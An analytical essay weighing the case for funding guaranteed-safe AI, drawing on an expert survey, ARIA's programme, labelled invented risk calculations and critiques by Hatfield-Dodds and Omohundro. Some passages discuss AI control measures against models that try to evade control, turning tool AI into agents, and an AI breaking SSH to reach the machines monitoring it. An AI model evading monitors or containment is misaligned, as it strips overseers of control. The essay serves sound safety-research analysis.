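The best evidence of opinion beyond the vocal critics comes from *Expert Survey*, by O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025). They invited 515 specialists to rate 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. One area was "building verifiable and robust AI architectures", and its description mentioned guaranteed-safe AI by name.

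Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each area on a five-point scale. The importance statement was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The tractability statement was that another $10 million over two years would produce significant, measurable progress.

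Twelve people rated verifiable architectures, and they disagreed more than respondents did about any other area, with a variance of 2.63 for importance and 2.97 for tractability. Answers spread evenly over the scale would give a variance of about 2, so many answers must have been near the two ends. A variance of 2.97 is also possible only if the average is between roughly 2 and 4, so as a group they neither strongly agreed nor strongly disagreed that the money would bring progress.

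O'Brien and colleagues encouraged people to skip areas they did not know well, so the twelve who rated this one presumably felt able to judge it. Unfamiliarity therefore does not easily explain the low marks some of them gave. But if informed specialists had generally considered the approach infeasible, most of the tractability ratings would have been low.

O'Brien and colleagues ranked the areas by multiplying average importance by average tractability, and verifiable architectures did not make the top fifteen. Nine of those fifteen areas are about evaluating, detecting or monitoring harms, the kind of empirical work that Dalrymple considered insufficient on its own. Verifiable architectures are also missing from a separate list of nine areas that respondents rated important but harder to make progress on. We would expect them there if most specialists had wanted guarantees but doubted that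 anyone could provide them. The high variance in the importance ratings suggests that the twelve also disagreed about how much harm guarantees would prevent.

A close relative of guaranteed-safe AI did make the top fifteen. AI control, developed by the non-profit Redwood Research, uses measures such as monitoring to try to make AI systems safe to use even if they attempt to evade control. Ammann writes that both approaches aim at similar levels of capability and try to contain a powerful AI system without making it trustworthy. AI control does this without a formal world model or a proof. The survey listed it as control mechanisms for untrusted models, which averaged 4 for importance and 4.25 for tractability. Only four people rated it, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that specialists liked the idea of containment and were divided about basing it on proof.

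The survey could be biased in either direction. O'Brien and colleagues first invited researchers who had been lead authors on work the team considered typical of each area. For verifiable architectures, that work included the joint paper and a paper by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, so advocates may have been among the twelve. Nobody can check, because the answers were anonymous. In the other direction, two years and $10 million are better suited to designing tests than to inventing mathematical languages, and ARIA's budget was more than seven times as large. The survey's description also combined guaranteed-safe AI with other verifiable designs.

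O'Brien and colleagues advise readers to treat the results as directional and recommend further research into the reasons behind the ratings. The survey ended more than a year before AI agents helped verify a whole operating-system kernel, so the same people might rate tractability differently now. Nobody appears to have surveyed researchers about why they did not work on guaranteed-safe AI.

### Money, skills and time

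Some people had practical reasons for staying away. The project list started from a forecast that human-level AI was likely by 2027. One commenter estimated that, even with powerful AI assistance, the plan would take at least a five-to-ten-year Manhattan Project, so most of it would not be ready in time. Omohundro answered that AI would do most of the work. The commenter accepted this but worried more about people, since programmers would have to change how they worked and much existing infrastructure, some of it physical, would need upgrading. Omohundro called the human response the great unknown and suspected that big changes would come only after AI had caused disasters.

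This commenter understood the plan and objected to its expected timing, without claiming that proofs are impossible. That is also a judgment, and parts of it are now outdated. Since AI agents helped verify xv6, the effort that proofs require is a weaker reason to stay away than it was in 2024, but replacing physical infrastructure is no faster than before.

Goldhaber's bet on an unpickable lock suggests what publicity achieved without funding. He had expected at least one relevant project combining software with a physical device to start within about six months. When none did, he told Hatfield-Dodds that he now put his chance of winning below 10 per cent, though he did not concede. The project list came with no grants or jobs, so readers may not have responded because they were unconvinced or because nobody would pay them.

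ARIA's theory grants drew many people from mathematics and theoretical computer science. A lack of skills may explain why AI safety researchers did not do this work themselves, but ARIA found others who could. It is less clear whether money would have attracted machine-learning specialists, because ARIA cancelled its grant for them before choosing a team.

No frontier laboratory seems to have published an assessment of guaranteed-safe AI or a reason for not investing in it. In her 2025 post, Ammann wrote that, as she understood it, the companies had no concrete measures yet for containing very capable AI, expected to have better ideas by the time they needed them, and in some cases had promised to pause if they did not. This is an advocate's summary, and we can't tell from it whether the companies had examined her proposal and rejected it.

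Private funders have said equally little. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder, gave money to Redwood's work on AI control. O'Brien and colleagues also report that Google DeepMind endorsed the approach. Backing AI control doesn't show whether these organizations studied guaranteed-safe AI and turned it down or never considered it.

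Cheaper proofs should make it easier to tell the explanations apart. If cost and a shortage of skills were the main obstacles, we should now see more people start working on guaranteed-safe AI, including its physical applications. If the main obstacle was doubt about world models and specifications, people will use proofs for software and mathematics but still avoid open-ended settings. So far the prominent uses, such as OpenAI's proofs in Lean and the verified kernel, are all in software and mathematics. That fits the second possibility, but cheap proofs would be useful in those fields first in either case.

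## Was more funding justified?

Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that the approach is worth serious investment "ex ante", meaning on what people could know beforehand, and that no critique she had met undermined this. Because she does not promise success, a failed programme would not prove her wrong. To answer her, a critic has to show that success was too unlikely, or worth too little, to justify the funding.

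She wants to fund an "anytime" portfolio of methods that mature at different speeds. Nobody knows when very capable AI will arrive, so she wants the best methods available at each stage to be as effective as possible. Testing is available now, while proof might take longer but give stronger assurance. A funder who backed only testing would have nothing stronger to offer later.

A portfolio also benefits when its parts fail for different reasons. If red-teamers and a gatekeeper each miss one dangerous output in ten, and their misses are unrelated, only one in a hundred gets past both. A proof covers rare combinations of events that testers seldom try, so the two methods should often complement each other. But testers may also miss a harm that nobody thought of when writing the specification.

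In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds calls a portfolio approach "really valuable in such a new field", and he has said he supports work on guaranteed-safe AI as part of one. The portfolio argument is a reason to include guaranteed-safe AI, but it doesn't establish how much to spend, and Ammann gives no figure. Whether "serious investment" means £5 million or £500 million depends on estimates that Ammann and Hatfield-Dodds would make very differently.

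### An invented calculation

To estimate the fraction of AI risk that the approach would remove, we can multiply the chance that it works by the chance that it works in time and by the share of the risk it would cover. The inputs below are invented to show how the disagreement works, and neither side has proposed them.

| | Optimist | Sceptic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that it works | 0.3 | 0.02 | 15 |
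| Chance that it works in time | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Share of the risk covered | 0.2 | 0.02 | 10 |
| Product | 0.03 | 0.00008 | 375 |

The optimist expects to remove 3 per cent of the risk, and the sceptic less than 0.01 per cent. Neither set of inputs is absurd. The gap is so wide because moderate disagreements over each input multiply. Even if the sceptic accepted the optimist's estimate for timing, their results would still differ by a factor of 150. Making proofs easier to produce has not settled the argument, partly because it mostly affects timing, while the sceptic's main doubts concern world models and specifications.

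A funder who cannot tell which of them is right might take a weighted average. If the optimist has a one in ten chance of being right, the average is about 0.003, which is 38 times the sceptic's figure. This supports some early funding, even if the funder thinks the optimist is probably wrong. But every neglected proposal has an optimist, and averaging favours whoever makes the largest claims, so the funder also needs some independent reason to trust the optimist's inputs.

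### Closed domains and general AI

The inputs also depend on each other, because a narrower aim is easier to achieve but covers less of the risk. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that verified controllers for power grids have an 80 per cent chance of working and would cover 1 per cent of the risk, while a plan to contain general AI has a 2 per cent chance of working and would cover 60 per cent. Leaving timing aside, the products are 0.008 and 0.012. Mistakenly multiplying the controllers' chance of success by the general plan's share of the risk would give 0.48, forty times the larger of the two products.

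Hatfield-Dodds's complaint about shifting scope is, in effect, that advocates switch between claiming that guaranteed-safe AI is feasible and claiming that it is important. He allowed that the two claims often come from different people, but one person switches between them in a discussion of *Provably Safe AI*, the 2024 project list.

Ben Goldhaber and Steve Omohundro begin the list with a forecast of superhuman AI in 2028 or 2029. A commenter with a background in cryptography asked whether anyone could formalise social systems and the properties people want them to have. Omohundro suggested formalising mechanisms such as prediction markets and quadratic voting, in which each extra vote on an issue costs more than the last. The commenter found this more feasible but pointed out that it did nothing about AI-designed bioweapons, and could not see how it offered an alternative to pausing AI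 development. Omohundro replied that only the initial stage was this modest, and that nobody could build the more advanced solutions without it.

Starting with the easy part is reasonable. But a funder should value the early stage for what it achieves on its own, plus the chance that it leads to the later one. Omohundro does not estimate that chance in his reply.

Ammann's better answer is that an AI system can be very general while the outputs people accept from it are narrow. People could keep a powerful system in a secure container and take out only grid schedules, supply plans and verified software, which a checker can handle. She can therefore consistently argue that a narrow method helps with a general danger. But developers would still release chatbots and general-purpose agents, which the container would not affect, so she can claim only that the method addresses a modest share of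 the risk.

### Competition and the added loop

Hatfield-Dodds's next objection is that explicit software will not outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best, so developers would keep using machine learning for those tasks and someone would still have to manage the risks. Omohundro, in a comment on Ammann's post, answers that nobody wants to eliminate machine learning. He would let a neural network do any computation, provided it returns a solution and a proof that the solution meets the specification.

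This answers one version of the objection, since the gatekeeper checks only the output. But Omohundro also claims that an AI system that accepts only formal problems could do just as well on anything people want solved. That holds only for problems someone can state formally, which excludes writing letters, having conversations and making decisions in unfamiliar situations.

A company saves time and money by skipping the proof, even where a formal statement exists. David Dalrymple's 2024 plan did not need guaranteed systems to match unrestricted AI, because it relied on an agreement among the main developers. Without an agreement, Hatfield-Dodds's objection holds for much of the market. ARIA has since judged a timely international agreement less likely.

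He also argues that people would turn "tool AI", which answers questions but takes no action of its own, into an agent. Once a developer releases one, somebody will ask it for the best next action, as commands for a robot they have set up, and write a program that repeats the question after every action. Hatfield-Dodds says that this trivial loop is, in general, the only difference between a tool and an agent.

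Omohundro agrees that the conversion is easy and says his work is about this problem. His solution is to put the check at the equipment. The AI system in the cold store already works in such a loop, proposing a new setting every hour for the gatekeeper to check. Giving the AI system more independence would not let it send a setting that fails the check.

The answer works for equipment that has a gatekeeper, but not for the robot in Hatfield-Dodds's example, whose owner has no reason to install one. Omohundro admits that the problem would be simpler if powerful AI needed trillion-dollar data centres, which governments could regulate. But he took results from small models in early 2025 as a sign that AI running on a phone might be able to cause harm, and he concludes that people must build infrastructure that powerful AI cannot subvert.

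That is a much larger job, because people would have to protect every power station, laboratory machine and network that an attacker might want to reach, rather than contain a few systems in a few laboratories. In the calculation, the share of the risk covered rises, but the chance of finishing in time falls.

### What the next pound buys

The calculation estimates the value of the whole approach, but a funder decides whether to add money to what others are already spending. Suppose the optimist is right and ARIA's £59 million buys the entire 0.03 reduction in risk, an average of about 0.005 for every £10 million. If another £10 million would raise the chance of success from 30 to 31 per cent, it would reduce the risk by a further 0.001, a fifth of the average. If the same £10 million could reduce the risk by 0.002 through better monitoring of AI agents, the optimist should fund the monitoring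 instead.

These numbers are invented too, but O'Brien and colleagues collected tractability ratings for the same kind of decision, an extra $10 million for one research area. Their survey listed formal verification of AI systems separately from verifiable architectures, the area that divided respondents most. Formal verification ranked 54th of the 76 areas with enough answers to rank. Eleven people rated it, and their averages were 3.82 out of 5 for importance and 3.09 for tractability, where 3 means neutral. Nine people rated the oversight and monitoring of AI agents at 4.67 and 4.22, and they largely agreed.

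O'Brien and colleagues recommend spending sums under $10 million over the next two years on independent tests of dangerous capabilities, tools that help people oversee AI systems, and environments for testing many agents together. A funder with a few million dollars in early 2025 therefore had a reasonable case for choosing these instead of guaranteed-safe AI. The survey's definition of tractability counts against programmes as long and expensive as ARIA's, so its ranking is weaker evidence about the first £59 million.

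The case for the first funding was stronger than the case for adding to it. In early 2024 there was hardly any funding for quantitative guarantees, and people who knew the subject disagreed strongly about whether they were possible. Paying for research into that question was worth more than the sceptic's estimate suggests, because even a clear failure would have informed later funders. Once ARIA had committed £59 million, a second funder would have needed to identify something ARIA was leaving out.

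### Would better AI have done the work anyway?

ARIA's own rule is that its programmes should pursue capabilities that are unlikely to appear without its help, and Ammann restates it in her 2026 plan. ARIA cancelled the machine-learning work in late 2025 because it expected many of the capabilities to appear anyway, so the work no longer met that rule.

Some proponents had warned about this. In July 2024, Goldhaber and Omohundro advised preparing for powerful future AI tools instead of putting large efforts into building systems with the tools then available. They imagined a team spending a year on software that uses AI to control an industrial process safely. Two years later, they thought, an AI tool might produce a verified version in an afternoon from a statement of the requirements. By their argument, some money spent in 2024 would have paid for work that was about to become cheap.

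Ammann made a similar observation in 2025 while arguing that AI would soon help people write world models. She cited WorldCoder, a system in which an AI agent writes its world model as a program, and noted that this ability was appearing without large sums of funding. That makes the approach look more feasible but weakens the case for funding that ability. A commenter who works on guaranteed-safe AI saw the same trend as an advantage, since each new generation of language models makes the approach stronger.

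Theory is the part that AI was least likely to supply by 2026. AI systems had become very good at proving statements by then, but choosing which definitions a whole field should use is a different task. ARIA's theory teams are trying to define one mathematical language for combining discrete software, continuous physics, random events and uncertainty that nobody can put a probability on. Ammann compares the most ambitious form of this work to Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, the basis for the database language SQL.

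The AI-assisted proof of xv6 and the port of CompCert also relied on foundations that people had built earlier. Early theory can therefore become more valuable once AI can use it. Neither project depended on ARIA's theory, so it is still unknown whether that theory will become more valuable too.

The case for funding tools early is weaker. Ammann argues that existing proof software was designed for people and will not cope with many AI agents working at once. She wants a database that accepts a theorem only with a valid proof, and a checker fast enough to keep up with the agents. These tools may become important at larger scales. But a commercial coding agent and existing proof tools were enough for xv6, and AI had become especially good at writing software, including tools of this kind. The case is stronger for interfaces that help people audit specifications, because better AI does not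 by itself make them more careful.

Applications in physical systems depend on work that is slower than writing proofs. The supply-chain team interviewed more than 80 people to learn how medicines reach patients, and a power company still has to decide whether to trust a new controller, however quickly a machine writes the proof. On timing alone, AI progress was less likely to make this funding redundant than any other except funding for theory. Yet ARIA ended the second phase of physical applications too, without claiming that AI would do that work by default.

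### If only the software succeeds

The calculation counts only the general aim of containing dangerous AI. It leaves out anything useful the programme might produce if that aim fails, most likely verified software for hospitals, power grids and communications.

Ammann thinks verified software could bring a very large benefit and could plausibly end the contest between attackers and defenders. An AI system that finds bugs helps attackers as much as defenders, since both can run it on the same program. But a proof that a program has no bugs of a certain kind leaves attackers none of that kind to exploit.

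*Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* (2025), an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, is more cautious. It warns that a system may still have many security holes even if one of its components is verified. Omohundro gives an example. Most memory chips are vulnerable to Rowhammer, an attack in which a program accesses memory in a pattern that flips bits in neighbouring rows. If a proof assumes that memory keeps whatever the program stored there, its guarantee would fail under this attack, even if every step of the proof were correct. He thinks a full solution would probably need a model of the chip's physics.

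The economic value could still cover the cost. Ammann's plan is to find applications that could be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year once widely used. Suppose the programme had only a 5 per cent chance of bringing one application, worth £200 million a year, into use six years earlier. The expected benefit would be £60 million, slightly more than ARIA's budget for the programme, before subtracting running costs or discounting later years. These inputs are also invented, but the example shows that a public agency could justify the spending without relying on any argument about dangerous AI.

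A philanthropist whose money is reserved for AI safety needs a stricter test, because banks, governments and software companies already have reasons to pay for security. Commenters on Ammann's post disagreed about whether better software security counts as AI safety. It seems reasonable to count it when controlling AI depends on something the software protects.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a design that passes this test. It protects the weights of running AI models with formally verified protocols and hardware that lets data flow in only one direction. RAND says operators could build such centres now with proven technology, although limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for general use. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

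In a smaller example from the LessWrong essay, an AI control researcher asked the essay's author to make sure that SSH was not broken, because "my survival plan routes through SSH a lot". SSH is the standard protocol for logging in to servers remotely, and software of this kind is on ARIA's list of suggested targets. An AI system that could break SSH might reach the machines that are supposed to monitor it. A verified payment system would also be useful, but an AI safety budget should not pay for it.

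### Who would require a guarantee?

Even a working method has little effect if nobody wants to use it. *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025), a qualitative survey of industry and academia, concludes that verification is useful in selected projects but that industrial adoption remains limited. In a comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro conceded that this low use is some evidence of serious obstacles, but he thought the past was a poor guide because adversaries would become much more powerful and AI much better at mathematics. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, also expected AI to bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering after decades on the fringe. If he is right, companies will pay for much of the verified software themselves, which would make the method more useful but public funding for it less necessary.

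Goldhaber and Omohundro expected demand for anything beyond software to follow a disaster, because societies tend to respond to threats only after harm has occurred and then want protection immediately. They quoted a prediction market that put the chance of an AI "warning shot" before 20 October 2026 at 29 per cent, and recommended having plans and small demonstration networks ready in advance. This is a sound argument for modest funding, since plans cost little and would be hard to write well in the week after a blackout.

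By the autumn of 2026 there was strong political interest in slowing AI development, but little of it concerned formal proofs, and companies could meet all the demands described here without them. IFP, an American think tank, reports that over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called in July for the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for outside evaluators in the laboratories, industry coordination and global cooperation. Later that month, according to the Associated Press, six technology companies and President Trump signed a voluntary accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

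IFP also recommends that governments prepare "verification measures", but this isn't support for guaranteed-safe AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines verification in this context as checking that all parties follow agreed rules, for example that states widely deploy powerful models only after evaluating their risks. Inspectors could do much of this without formal proofs.

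Formal methods could still help with part of the job. Ammann points out that countries which don't trust each other could use proofs to show that a data centre had not exceeded an agreed amount of computing, without revealing what it was computing. A tester's report is harder to share, because the other side may need to see sensitive data before believing it. Such proofs would need trustworthy hardware, but not a world model of a power grid or an epidemic.

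Safety cases are another possible use for guarantees. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI also made a statement about safety cases in September 2026. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) treats formal verification as one of several kinds of evidence, along with expert judgement. Anyone who relies on a proof would have to show that the verified model matches the real system. A developer could include a guarantee in a safety case, or leave it out if tests and expert judgement were cheaper and the reader accepted them. A regulator could remove that choice by requiring quantitative evidence, much as Dalrymple and colleagues wanted, but the accord has no legal force.

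A slowdown could also help by giving researchers more time. Omohundro signed an earlier open letter calling for a pause, but he expects any pause to be short and thinks it would have lasting value only if people used it to develop provable safety. If a slowdown raised the chance of finishing in time to 0.8 for both sides in the invented calculation, the optimist's figure would rise from 0.03 to 0.048 and the sceptic's from 0.00008 to 0.00032. The sceptic's figure would quadruple but remain very small, because the sceptic mainly doubts that anyone can build the models at all.
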